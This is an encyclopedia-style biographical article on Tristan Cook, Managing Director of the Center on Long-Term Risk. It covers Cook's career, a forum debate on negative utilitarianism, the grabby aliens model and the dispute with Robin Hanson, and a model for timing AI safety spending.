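# Tristan Cook: research career and work at the Center on Long-Term Risk

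## Education, first writings on suffering, and roles at the Center on Long-Term Risk

Tristan Cook is a mathematician by training and the Managing Director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity that tries to reduce suffering in the long-term future. Cook joined CLR as a summer research fellow in 2021, stayed on as a researcher, and became its leader in early 2025. Cook's main published works are two long modelling pieces from 2022, one on how likely humanity is to meet expanding alien civilizations and one on how fast funders should spend money on AI safety.

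This work belongs to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists worry about existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. CLR concentrates on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale in the long-term future. A footnote in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) gives a more technical definition, which requires the suffering to be significant relative to the suffering one already expects the future to contain. CLR thinks such outcomes would most likely come about through very powerful AI, so it is interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

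The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) started in 2011 as a student group in Switzerland. It did its early research under the name Foundational Research Institute and coined the term "s-risk" in 2016. It moved from Berlin to London in late 2019. Around the end of 2021 it had about fourteen full-time equivalents. By November 2026 its staff page listed nine employees and four research affiliates. In a mid-2026 update, CLR described two streams of research, one on how AI models acquire malicious personalities and one on how AI systems could bargain without catastrophic conflict. It also makes grants and runs the summer fellowship through which Cook came to CLR.

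### Education and career

Cook studied mathematics at the University of Warwick and the University of Cambridge, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page as it stood on 20 November 2026. Neither that page nor an older version, from some time between the 2023 fellowship and January 2025, gives degree titles or years, and the two versions list the universities in opposite orders. Cook's profile on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, doesn't mention education, so the degrees, their dates and their order remain unconfirmed.

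The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* lists Cook in the first of two cohorts of seven, as part of a fellowship that ran from the end of June to the end of October 2021. The next year's advertisement, *Apply to CLR as a researcher or summer research fellow!* (Chi, 2022), gives an idea of the job. Fellows spent nine weeks on their own project with a CLR researcher as mentor, while permanent researchers chose and pursued their questions independently.

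Three of the 2021 fellows, unnamed in the review, went on to permanent posts at CLR. Cook was probably one of them, since Cook worked there as a researcher in 2022, but CLR's annual reviews for 2021, 2022 and 2025 do not give a start date for the appointment.

Cook researched s-risk macrostrategy. Macrostrategy is the study of which large-scale causes and considerations should guide efforts to shape the long-term future. S-risk macrostrategy focuses on reducing suffering, including whether people already working on the problem have overlooked something important. The older staff page listed Cook's interests as practical applications of anthropic reasoning, macrostrategy and decision theory. Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer at a particular place and time. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs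 and goals.

In 2022 Cook worked outside the largest research group at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studied the causes of conflict between AI systems. CLR grouped Cook with the researchers Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo, and said that Cook's two models served mainly to inform its own priorities. For example, whether humanity's descendants are likely to meet alien civilizations affects how much conflict the far future may hold.

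For 2023, Cook planned to model the spread of information hazards (true information that can cause harm when shared) and to help finish calculating the value of extra work on existential risks and s-risks under different AGI timelines (probability distributions over when AGI will arrive). Cook's forum profile has no posts on either project. Cook also mentions work there, with no post about it, on "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that acting in ways that are good by distant agents' values makes it more likely that they will act in ways that are good by one's own.

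By late 2024 Cook had moved from research to running CLR's Community & Engagement team. In the handover announcement of 31 January 2025, the departing Executive Director, Jesse Clifton, praised Cook's work as team lead "over the past few months" and singled out the redesign of CLR's introductory fellowships (Clifton, 2025). Clifton was leaving the post after coming to doubt that anyone can tell whether work on s-risks reduces suffering on balance. Cook took over as Managing Director, and Mia Taylor, who had led the empirical research team, became interim Research Director. Taylor left in August 2025 and Cook stayed on as Managing Director, according to that December's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (Cook, 2025).

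| Role | Dates | Page that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Student of mathematics, Warwick and Cambridge | No dates on the staff pages | Center on Long-Term Risk, staff page of November 2026 |
| CLR Summer Research Fellow | Programme ran from late June to late October 2021 | Center on Long-Term Risk, review of 2021 |
| Researcher, s-risk macrostrategy | Start date unknown; in post during 2022 | Center on Long-Term Risk, annual review for 2022; Center on Long-Term Risk, older staff page |
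| Lead of the Community & Engagement team | The months before January 2025 | Clifton |
| Managing Director | Announcement on 31 January 2025; still in post on 20 November 2026 | Clifton; Center on Long-Term Risk, staff page of November 2026 |

### The question about suffering in March 2021

Little is public about how Cook came to work on suffering in particular, but a few remarks concern involvement in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In a forum reply collected in *All of Tristan Cook's Comments + Replies*, Cook recalls helping to put together the curriculum for an effective altruism fellowship, mostly by combining two existing ones, and says that this "definitely got me more involved". In another reply, Cook mentions running a podcast discussion meeting at a local group. Cook does not name the group or date either activity.

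Cook's earliest dated writing on suffering is a short post from 9 March 2021, more than three months before the fellowship began. In *Tristan Cook's Quick takes*, Cook (2021) raised a question in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. He asked whether absolute negative utilitarianism has a more acceptable worst implication than classical utilitarianism. Absolute negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so one world is better than another exactly when it contains less suffering in total. Classical utilitarianism adds up happiness and subtracts suffering.

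The awkward implication of classical utilitarianism is the Repugnant Conclusion. For any world of very happy people, a world where everyone's life is barely worth living would be better if it had enough people, because their small surpluses of happiness add up to a larger total.

Cook called the negative view's counterpart to the Repugnant Conclusion the "Omela Conclusion", after Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Cook wrote that for any state of affairs there is a better one in which a single life is hellish and everyone else is free from suffering. This holds only if the first world contains enough suffering. If a hellish life is as bad as a billion pinpricks, then a world with one such life and no other suffering is better than one in which two billion people each suffer a pinprick. Cook found this easier to accept than the Repugnant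 Conclusion, wondered how many readers shared the intuition, and asked whether it should count slightly in favour of the negative view.

Gregory Lewis, another forum contributor, answered three days later at much greater length. In a part of the answer that helped Cook's case, Lewis argued that classical utilitarians also add up suffering, so they must accept that many small reductions in pain can outweigh one person's descent into hell. They have to accept both conclusions, while people who hold the negative view have to accept only one.

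But Lewis thought the comparison was badly set up, since one can always make a theory look good by picking a mild counterexample to it and a harsh one to its rival. A fair test would look for the worst case for each theory on the point where they disagree, which is whether happiness can outweigh suffering. For the classical view, that case is the "very repugnant conclusion" that enough barely worthwhile lives make up for any number of awful ones, a conclusion the negative view avoids.

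Lewis credited the case against the negative view to the researcher Carl Shulman. World A is a near-utopia where trillions of people or more live in almost perfect bliss, but each of them once suffers a pinprick or an hour in a queue. World Z has far fewer people, say a billion, and all of them live like the child in Omelas. On the negative view, only the pinpricks in A matter, so Z ranks higher once A is big enough. If a billion pinpricks are as bad as one hellish life, as assumed above, A needs more than a billion billion inhabitants. The exact rate hardly matters, because A can always be made larger. Lewis found this result far worse than the very repugnant conclusion and called absolute negative utilitarianism a "non-starter".

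Cook had also claimed that the negative view was not anti-egalitarian and that it avoided the "sadistic conclusion", on which adding miserable lives to a world can be better than adding happy ones. Lewis disputed both claims using the same pair of worlds. Replacing half the people in A with half the people in Z reduces total suffering, so the negative view implies that the new world is better, although it is far more unequal and much worse for the people in it. If one starts with half of A and has to add people, the view also implies that adding the tormented half of Z is better than adding the blissful other half of A.

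Lewis suggested that people with negative leanings could avoid the problem by giving priority to severe suffering rather than to all suffering. Pinpricks could then never add up to a hellish life. But classical utilitarians can make a similar change, for example by ignoring happiness below some threshold, and Lewis thought the revised classical view would still be better.

Cook replied the next day and conceded several points. On the main example, Cook wrote "definitely lean A > Z", which is the opposite of what the negative view implies. Cook had not considered the problem of mismatched counterexamples and thought it important. Cook also admitted that the original post had confused the view that happiness exists but does not count with the view that no life can rise above zero. Cook maintained that the second view does not have the anti-egalitarian result, but agreed with Lewis that the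 first does.

Cook still had a doubt about a version of A in which the bliss and the pinpricks fall on different beings, so that an enormous number of people live in perfect bliss while an equal number of other beings exist just long enough to feel one pinprick each. The negative view treats this world exactly like A, but Cook was much less sure that it was better than Z. Everyone who suffers in A is richly compensated within the same life, while nobody who suffers in the altered version gets anything. Earlier in the reply, Cook had made the related point that being willing to put up with some suffering for one's own benefit is different from endorsing its infliction on one person for the benefit of another. This is a real difficulty for Shulman's example, which may be persuasive partly because each person who feels a pinprick gets so much bliss in return. But it does not save the negative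 view, which ignores both the compensation and who receives it.

Cook did not state a settled ethical position in the exchange or connect it with the fellowship. Working at the Center on Long-Term Risk would not establish Cook's position either, because only one of the three reasons the center gave donors in 2022 for caring about s-risks appeals to an ethics focused on suffering. The others are that the future may not be good enough in expectation to make preventing extinction the priority, and that few longtermists work on s-risks.

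On 21 February 2022, after the fellowship, Cook posted a diagram of how s-risks relate to existential risks. It has separate axes for the expected value and the expected disvalue of the world's whole past and future, assuming both are finite. Under the definitions Cook drew from it, the two categories overlap, but some s-risks are not existential risks. Humanity permanently losing control to an AI that creates suffering on a huge scale would be both, while a future that keeps most of its potential value but contains an astronomical amount of suffering would be only an s-risk. A single scale of net value would tend to hide the second case, since the good could cancel out the bad.

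### Publications

Cook has published mainly on the EA Forum, with some pieces also on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI. CLR's author page for Cook lists only Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). The fuller list below comes from Cook's forum profile and short posts. The LessWrong date of the aliens report comes from LessWrong's *Grabby Aliens* page, and the LessWrong version of the latest annual review comes from CLR's *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

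| Date | Post | Venue |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2021 | Short post on negative utilitarianism | EA Forum |
| 21 February 2022 | Diagram of existential risks and s-risks | EA Forum |
| 23 April 2022 | *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* | EA Forum, LessWrong |
| 26 July 2022 | *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* | EA Forum |
| 24 October 2022 | *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, with Guillaume Corlouer | EA Forum, CLR's site |
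| 29 November 2022 | Short follow-up on spending under uncertainty | EA Forum, LessWrong |
| 16 December 2022 | *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* | EA Forum |
| 16 January 2023 | *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* | EA Forum |
| 20 February to 21 March 2023 | Short posts on small donors, anthropic reasoning and saving money to give later | EA Forum |
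| 31 January 2025 | *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, by Clifton, with a part by Cook and Taylor | EA Forum |
| 4 December 2025 | *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, with CLR | EA Forum, LessWrong, CLR's site |

("Neartermists" are people who give priority to those alive now or soon. A donor "funges" with another when a gift mostly frees up the other donor's money for something else.)

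The aliens report and the spending report are by far the longest of these, with estimated reading times on the forum of 51 and 36 minutes. The other research posts take between two and six minutes. The list includes no journal article, although CLR said in 2022 that Cook planned to publish the aliens work academically. It also includes no new posts between March 2023 and January 2025. Cook's move into community building and CLR's caution about publishing may each explain part of that gap. CLR keeps much of its research private because it thinks drawing attention to s-risks could do harm.

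## The grabby aliens report and the dispute with Robin Hanson

Cook's first long piece of research was about how likely humanity is to share the universe with expanding alien civilizations. Cook began it during the 2021 fellowship, supervised by Daniel Kokotajlo, and published it in April 2022 as *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. It rebuilds an argument that the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors had made a year earlier, but reaches a different conclusion. Hanson, who had commented on a late draft, published a reply that July.

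### Why humanity looks early

*A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argued that humanity has appeared puzzlingly early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and a star like the Sun lives for about 10 billion years. Smaller, dimmer stars called red dwarfs can last up to 20,000 billion years. On the estimates Cook uses, about fifty times as many rocky planets orbit red dwarfs as orbit the brighter, shorter-lived stars in the Sun's range. If advanced life can evolve around red dwarfs, most civilizations should arise there, far in the future.

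The puzzle gets worse if life has to pass several "hard steps". A hard step is a stage on the way to advanced life, such as the first appearance of life, that has a small, constant chance of happening in any given year and would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n. So a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is about 10^n times as likely to produce advanced life as one that stays habitable for 5 billion, which is a thousand times as likely with three hard steps and a million times with six.

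Hanson's team calculated that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They proposed that grabby civilizations cut short the period in which advanced life can appear. A grabby civilization expands at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light, visibly changes the space it controls, and prevents new civilizations from arising there. If such civilizations will soon fill the universe, any civilization that arises independently has to arise early, so humanity's early appearance is unremarkable.

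They estimate that grabby civilizations probably control over a third of the universe already. We don't see these civilizations because they arrive soon after their light does, so they have already taken over most places from which they would be visible.

### Cook's model

Cook put probability distributions on eight quantities and updated them on the evidence. Four describe how difficult it is for life to develop: the number of hard steps, their average length, the time the easier steps take, and the chance of meeting any one-off requirements, such as an unusual kind of planet. Two describe habitability: the longest time any planet stays habitable and how hostile the early universe was. The last two are the share of civilizations that become grabby, which Cook let range from 1% to 100%, and the speed at which they expand, with a median of half the speed of light.

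Cook uses three versions of the starting beliefs, or priors. The "bullish" version gives high probability to few hard steps and therefore many civilizations, the "bearish" version to many steps and few civilizations, and the "balanced" version lies in between. Cook chose the balanced version to resemble an earlier estimate of scientific uncertainty about alien life. Its median is about one civilization in each volume the size of the observable universe.

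The first part of the model works out how often civilizations would arise if none got in another's way. The second part accounts for expansion. The fraction of space still free of grabby civilizations at time t is

g(t) = exp(−∫ f · α(b) · V(b,t) db),

where α(b) is the rate at which civilizations arise at time b, f is the share that become grabby, and V(b,t) is the volume that one starting at b would reach by t. The integral runs from the Big Bang to t. Multiplying the original arrival rate by g(t) gives the rate at which civilizations actually appear. If grabby civilizations are common, g(t) drops towards zero and produces the deadline that Hanson's team had in mind.

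Cook then updated on three facts: humanity arrived 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, its planet has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and has about one billion left, and humans see no grabby civilizations. Anyone who thinks aliens might be hiding can replace the last fact with a weaker one, that humanity is not inside a grabby civilization's territory.

### Three ways to reason from our own existence

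How strongly these facts count as evidence for aliens depends on one's theory of anthropic reasoning. The self-indication assumption weights each possible world by the number of observers like us it contains, while the self-sampling assumption weights it by the fraction of observers in some larger group, the "reference class", who are like us. In Cook's main version, and implicitly in the Hanson paper, the reference class is everyone living in a civilization that has not yet become grabby.

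Self-indication and self-sampling can favour different worlds. Suppose one world contains a single civilization, which is like ours, and another contains a thousand equally populous civilizations, ten of them like ours. Self-indication favours the second world by ten to one because it has ten times as many observers like us. Self-sampling favours the first by a hundred to one because all of its observers are like us, compared with only 1% in the second.

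Under anthropic decision theory, developed by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, a decision-maker keeps their prior over possible worlds instead of estimating which one they are probably in, and chooses the policy that would be best if all their copies followed it. Cook applied this by weighting each world by the product of its prior probability, the number of copies of the decision-maker whose civilizations become grabby, and the stakes for each of those copies. For a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare, the stakes are the resources that the copy's civilization will control. For an average utilitarian, who wants the highest average welfare, the stakes are that civilization's share of the resources of all grabby civilizations.

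The results for being alone in the observable universe, given that we see no grabby civilizations, are as follows.

| Approach | Bullish prior | Balanced prior | Bearish prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication (credence) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Self-sampling among pre-grabby civilizations (credence) | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| Anthropic decision theory, total utilitarian (decision weight) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
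| Anthropic decision theory, average utilitarian (decision weight) | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The percentages in the bottom two rows are wagers, which can depend on a person's ethics in a way that beliefs about aliens shouldn't. A total utilitarian with the balanced prior still thinks it quite possible that humanity is alone, but acts almost as if it were not, because worlds with many civilizations contain many more copies of the person making the same choice. An average utilitarian with the same evidence and prior bets the other way, because the choices of a civilization that is alone determine the average for the whole universe.

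The bets also depend on what happens when civilizations meet. Cook used toy models to show that a total utilitarian who thinks war between grabby civilizations is very likely should bet on humanity being alone, since war destroys much of the value of worlds with many civilizations. An average utilitarian who expects very profitable trade should bet that other grabby civilizations exist.

Of a million randomly drawn worlds, the same crowded world best fits the evidence under both self-indication and self-sampling. It has five hard steps and no habitable planets around red dwarfs. About 7,000 grabby civilizations arise per observable-universe-sized volume, and they already control 22% of space. Humanity would probably have to wait about 1.5 billion years to see one, and the chance of seeing one in the next century is about one in twenty million. Self-sampling still gives an 85% probability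 that humanity is alone, because the worlds where it is alone have more total weight, although none of them fits the evidence quite as well.

### The dispute over planets and hard steps

Cook differed from Hanson's team on the 85% figure and attributed the difference to a possible mistake in their anthropic reasoning. Earth has only about a billion habitable years left, and from this they had inferred that there were probably between three and eight hard steps. With more hard steps, successes tend to come closer to the end of a planet's habitable period, so humanity's late arrival on Earth suggests several steps. Cook accepted this inference only when humanity is compared with observers on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth, whereas the claim that humanity is early compares it with all civilizations, including those around red dwarfs.

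Cook argued that one has to use a single reference class consistently. Star formation is dying out, and all the life on planets like Earth will appear within about 50 billion years. Humanity therefore isn't particularly early among such planets, so there is little earliness for a deadline to explain.

The inference about hard steps changes when we compare ourselves with all civilizations. Cook illustrates this with equal numbers of planets habitable for 5 billion years and for 100 billion. If there are many hard steps, nearly all civilizations arise on the long-lived planets, so it is very surprising that we live on a short-lived one. Under the t^n rule, one hard step fits our arrival about ten times as well as two, and over 150 times as well as three. Cook concluded that many hard steps are incompatible with long-lived planets, and Hanson's argument depends on both.

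Hanson (2022), in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, praised the report as careful work but thought this illustration only restated the original point. The illustration contains no deadline, and Hanson's team had always said that without a deadline one must assume either few hard steps or short-lived planets. Cook's full model does include the deadline, but Hanson objected that its priors almost determined its result. The three priors have medians of zero, one and three hard steps. The longest habitable time has a median of about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson put the actual median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion.

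Hanson also separated two reasons why our living on a short-lived planet counts against long-lived planets being habitable. The first is that if they are habitable, there are more planets we could have been born on. This effect is modest, a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in the longest lifetime. The second is that long-lived planets have more time to complete the hard steps, and this effect is enormous when there are several steps. Hanson argued that a deadline cancels the second effect, because habitable time after aliens have taken a planet doesn't help life there complete the steps.

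Cook replied in the comments on the EA Forum version of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Cook conceded that the prior on hard steps had been naive, since the difficulty of particular steps in evolution gives independent reasons to expect more than three. But Cook stood by the criticism about reference classes and argued that the deadline reduces the advantage of long-lived planets less than Hanson thought. If planets first became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and aliens fill the universe at 20 billion, a long-lived planet still gets 15 billion years, three times as long as a planet like Earth, so its advantage is about 3^n, where n is the number of hard steps.

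This seems right, though accepting it means conceding a lot to Hanson. With five hard steps, the 50-billion-year planet from the earlier example has a 100,000-fold advantage over a 5-billion-year planet if there is no deadline, and a 243-fold advantage with Cook's deadline. The deadline removes most of the effect, but the remainder can still matter. In one run of Cook's full model with five hard steps, letting planets stay habitable for up to 10,000 billion years fitted the evidence about 2,000 times worse than capping habitability at 5 billion years, even with the deadline included.

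Cook also argued that a useful deadline needs a narrow range of conditions, with enough grabby civilizations to fill the universe but not so many that they take Earth before humans evolve.

The report's appendices allow a partial test of Hanson's complaint about the priors. When Cook replaced the prior on planet lifetimes with one centred on 500 billion years, the credence in being alone under the self-sampling assumption fell from 85% to about 58%. As Hanson pointed out, this run still used the old prior on hard steps.

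In a fairer test, every number of hard steps from one to thirty was equally likely, and the longest-lived planets stayed habitable for at least 30 billion years. The credence was then 59%, or 40% using only the weaker observation that we are not inside a grabby civilization. Cook reports that the original conclusion still holds under flat priors if the lower limit on planet lifetimes stays at 5 billion years.

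Hanson was therefore right that the confident 85% depends on allowing for a universe with only short-lived habitable planets. Cook says in the report that anyone certain that planets around longer-lived stars can support advanced life should conclude, even under self-sampling, that grabby civilizations are probably on their way. In a comment on the report, Cook put the self-sampling credence in being alone at about 30% for one version of that assumption and about 10% for another. The other priors matter too, since the run with flat priors gave 59%. A lot depends on whether planets around red dwarfs can support advanced life. Hanson's figure of 5,000 billion years doesn't settle that, because a planet can last that long without being suitable for life. Planets close enough to a red dwarf to have liquid water tend to keep one face permanently towards the star, and its flares may harm them.

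One forum commenter added that they may support less life at any one time because they receive less energy. Cook agreed that future models should include this, and expected it to weaken the self-sampling case for aliens by making humanity look less early.

Hanson also worried that Cook had used a formula for how much space is free instead of simulating civilizations that block one another, but doubted this made much difference.

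### Copies, simulations and distant agents

In a February 2023 post, Cook wrote that people should "reason in terms of decisions" and not use anthropic probabilities at all. If forced to choose a traditional theory, Cook would rank self-sampling with a broad reference class last. This is the version at issue in the dispute with Hanson.

The top-ranked approach was self-sampling with the narrowest possible reference class, which contains only observers with exactly one's own experiences. This approach only rules out worlds where nobody has those experiences. Self-indication ranked second.

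Cook tested each theory by whether it can lead to the choices one would have wanted to commit to in advance. Self-sampling with a narrow reference class passes if one treats one's choice as a choice for all one's copies, and self-indication passes if one treats it as affecting only oneself. With the wrong pairing, a person can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Cook preferred to choose for all the copies, and thought that self-sampling with a broad reference class could not pass the test with any standard decision theory.

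In practice, this brings Cook back towards Hanson's position. In the report, Cook calls total utilitarianism the more appealing of the two ethical views in a finite world, which favors betting on grabby civilizations. Cook was less sure about an infinite world, where adding up welfare no longer works and some of the fixes resemble averaging. But he thought trade might lead even average utilitarians to make the same bet.

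Cook took the same approach to the possibility that we live in a simulation. Using an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Cook calculated that a grabby civilization could simulate as many people as have ever lived with about 10^−17 of its resources for one second. Most observers like us might then be simulated, but the answers under self-indication and broad self-sampling stayed close to the original ones in every scenario Cook tried. In a later forum comment, Cook advised people to act as if they control all of their copies, at least one of which lives in an unsimulated universe. Cook thought that reasoning "I might be in a simulation" instead would rarely lead to different choices, but saw psychological risks in it.

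Contact with aliens is probably hundreds of millions of years away, but Cook argued that it matters to a charity now because humanity will probably hand control of the future to an AGI, and some of the AGI's values, commitments and ways of making decisions may then be fixed for good. People designing such systems could try to make later conflict with other civilizations less likely, which connects the report to CLR's research on conflict between AI systems. The argument depends on those early choices lasting for an extraordinarily long time, and Cook acknowledged that present actions may be unable to influence the far future at all.

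The choices of distant agents also matter for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the other topic of this kind in Cook's forum profile. Caspar Oesterheld introduced the idea in 2017. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) models it as a bargaining problem between similar agents who live in parts of a large universe that can't affect each other, and who don't know exactly what the others want.

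Cook writes in a footnote to the aliens report that such trade might extend to grabby civilizations humanity could never reach, but the model does not include this possibility.

CLR's *Overview* says this work is not currently a research priority. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that people's choices may be much more closely correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. If so, helping agents with different values would be only weak evidence of getting anything in return.

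A later EA Forum analysis, on which Cook gave feedback, used the aliens model's results as its best guess about how common space-faring civilizations are. It estimated that if humanity never expanded into space, other civilizations would eventually claim about 84% of the resources that humanity would have taken. That figure depends on counting the choices of one's exact copies. Without them, the analysis found the idea that others would take those resources mostly wrong. Barta's draft *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (2023) also argues against the grabby aliens hypothesis on anthropic grounds.

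## The case for faster spending on AI safety, made with Guillaume Corlouer

Cook's second long piece of 2022 is about how quickly funders should spend money on making AGI go well. Funders can spend the money now, or they can invest it and have more to spend later, at the risk that AGI arrives first. Cook and Corlouer built a mathematical model of this choice and concluded in October that funders were probably spending too slowly.

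Guillaume Corlouer's CV lists master's degrees in theoretical physics and mathematics, both from Paris (Corlouer, 2025). In 2022 Corlouer was finishing a doctorate in informatics at the University of Sussex, on how information flows between regions of the human brain during visual perception. From May to October that year, Corlouer also worked part-time on the spending model as a contractor for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). The model had begun as a fellowship project the previous summer. CLR lists Corlouer among its 2024 Summer Research Fellows.

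Cook and Corlouer both designed the model and wrote the article, while Cook wrote the code and ran the computations. Cook alone made the estimates that went into the model, and warned of having spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more".

### How the model works

Cook and Corlouer imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. The funder spends x_R a year on research and x_I a year on influence. Whatever is left, M, grows at the rate r:

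M′(t) = r(t)·M(t) − x_R(t) − x_I(t)

Research here means everything that would help make AGI safe if one had full control of the system, such as technical knowledge and skilled researchers. Influence means the degree of control over how developers build AGI, whether through personal contacts or through policy. The stock of research R changes according to

R′(t) = x_R(t)^η · R(t)^α + λ·R(t)

An η below 1 means that research spending has diminishing returns. Cook chose 0.3, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more new research. The exponent α sets whether existing research makes further research cheaper or more expensive, and Cook left it at zero. Existing research loses about 3% of its value a year, a rate set by λ. Influence follows a similar equation, but doubling the spending on it produces only 15% more, half of it is gone after 2.8 years, and competition eventually makes it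 fifty times as expensive as in 2015.

The two stocks combine into a single number for preparedness, S. The user sets how much each stock matters and how easily one can stand in for the other. The probability that AGI goes well if it arrives at time t is then an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l·(S(t) − S₀)))

Extra preparedness helps little at first, a lot in the middle of the curve, and little again once success is nearly certain. The constants l and S₀ represent how hard the problem is. The paper's appendix omits the reciprocal from this formula, evidently by mistake, since the text describes a logistic curve. "Going well" can mean avoiding an existential catastrophe or preventing an s-risk caused by AI, depending on what the user cares about.

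The funder wants to maximise

U = ∫₀^∞ Q(t)·p(t)·e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the funder's AGI timeline and d is a discount rate, which Cook put at 2% a year to allow for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. In words, U is the chance of success at each possible arrival date, weighted by how likely that date is and discounted, then added up over all dates.

The model can also include a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly how far away AGI is and can quickly spend some of the remaining money. The main results don't include it.

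Cook and Corlouer used optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a whole path over time, to find the best spending schedule. The method assigns a value, at every moment, to one more unit of money, of research and of influence. On the best path, the last dollar spent on research is worth as much as the last dollar spent on influence or the last dollar saved, since otherwise the funder could do better by moving money between them. This condition, the starting stocks and the requirement that the money run out by the end of the period give a set of equations that a computer can solve approximately. The solver sometimes returns a schedule that is better only than similar schedules, so the answer may not be the true optimum.

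### Results

With Cook's inputs, funders should have been spending at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% at the time. The table gives the approximate best yearly spending rate for 2022 to 2030, with the gain in U over a constant 4% a year in brackets.

| Difficulty of success | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
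|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25% chance of success if AGI had come in 2022) | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium (10% chance) | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard (4% chance) | 35% (12.3%) | 8% (5.85%) | 5 to 6.5% (1.55%) |

Short timelines always favour faster spending, but the effect of difficulty depends on the timeline. If AGI will probably come by 2030, a hard problem calls for the fastest spending, because money saved for the 2030s would mostly arrive too late. If the median is 2050, a hard problem calls for the slowest spending, because early spending would barely change the chance of success and there is time for the money to grow enough to make a difference.

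The size of the gain is less clear. For the middle case, with medium difficulty and a 2040 median, the paper's table lists a gain of 14.9% over the 4% policy, but the discussion gives around 30% for the same comparison. Cook and Corlouer call the table's figures lower bounds, but don't explain such a large gap. Their summary also gives a range of 15% to 50%, although six of the nine entries in the table are below 15%. All of these gains are relative. In the runs with Cook's best-guess inputs, U was about 0.32, so a gain of 14.9% would be worth roughly four percentage points.

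The results also depend on the funder's starting money, which Cook set at $4 billion, about an eighth of an estimated $32.3 billion in the effective altruism community. More than half of that $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the paper came out. In the model, halving the starting money cuts U from 0.32 to 0.22, and a funder with much less money should save more at first to reach the steep part of the S-curve later.

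The assumption that unspent money was growing at 20% a year also depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune. Without that fortune, the community's wealth had grown by only 6 or 7% a year since 2015. Cook and Corlouer had tested a growth rate of 5%, at which the best rate of spending was lower but still above funders' actual rate.

They presented a second model as further support. In it, the community has a growing stock of capacity, such as people, skills and trust, and can "crunch" by using some of it up on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. With a 2030 median, the best rate of crunching is 5 to 10% of capacity a year, but with medians of 2040 or 2050 it is at most 3%. These are rates of using capacity rather than money, so they are hard to compare with the 3% that funders were spending, and counting them as independent confirmation seems to me a stretch.

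On 29 November 2022 Cook added a simulation that replaced single best guesses with probability distributions for nearly every input and allowed investments to lose money. The best fixed policy was to spend 4 to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best policy was to spend about 8% a year until then and about 6% afterwards. Cook called these results preliminary because they used few samples. They are still a better guide than the 35% figure for a funder who doesn't know which combination of assumptions in the table is correct. They also reduce the disagreement, since the low end of the range, 4%, was the baseline policy in October.

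Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its treatment of safety research funded by others. If others fund little research, leaving it out is harmless, but if they fund a lot, the funder's spending schedule hardly matters. The model also holds diminishing returns constant, although funders in 2022 were short of good projects and people to vet them. One forum commenter suspected that much faster spending would do harm, for instance by giving effective altruism a reputation for extravagance.

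### Patient philanthropy and the objections of Dickens and Trammell

Patient philanthropy is the idea that donors can often do more good by investing their money and giving it away later, perhaps much later. A donor who cares equally about present and future people has no inherent reason to give sooner. Waiting is better as long as the money grows faster than good opportunities disappear.

Michael Dickens, who writes about the timing of donations, built an earlier model that gives lower spending rates than Cook's. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing how much research is needed or when AGI will come. If they have funded too little research when AGI arrives, everyone dies; otherwise, they get a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining money. With a median AGI date of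 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. With a median ten years away, it is 5% a year for the first decade and 1 to 2% after that.

Much of the gap between the two models probably comes from that leftover money. Dickens's first draft gave it no value and minimised the chance of extinction, as Cook's model in effect does. In that draft, optimal spending was far higher each decade, and under some conditions it was best to spend everything at once. Dickens changed this because high spending is the obvious result when money in a model is good for only one thing. Even so, Dickens put the chance that longtermists were spending too slowly at over 50%.

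Philip Trammell, an economist whose work on patient philanthropy Cook and Corlouer had used, sent several pages of comments on their paper. He thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who could direct the whole AI safety budget, but he also thought mistakes in the model made its numbers unreliable.

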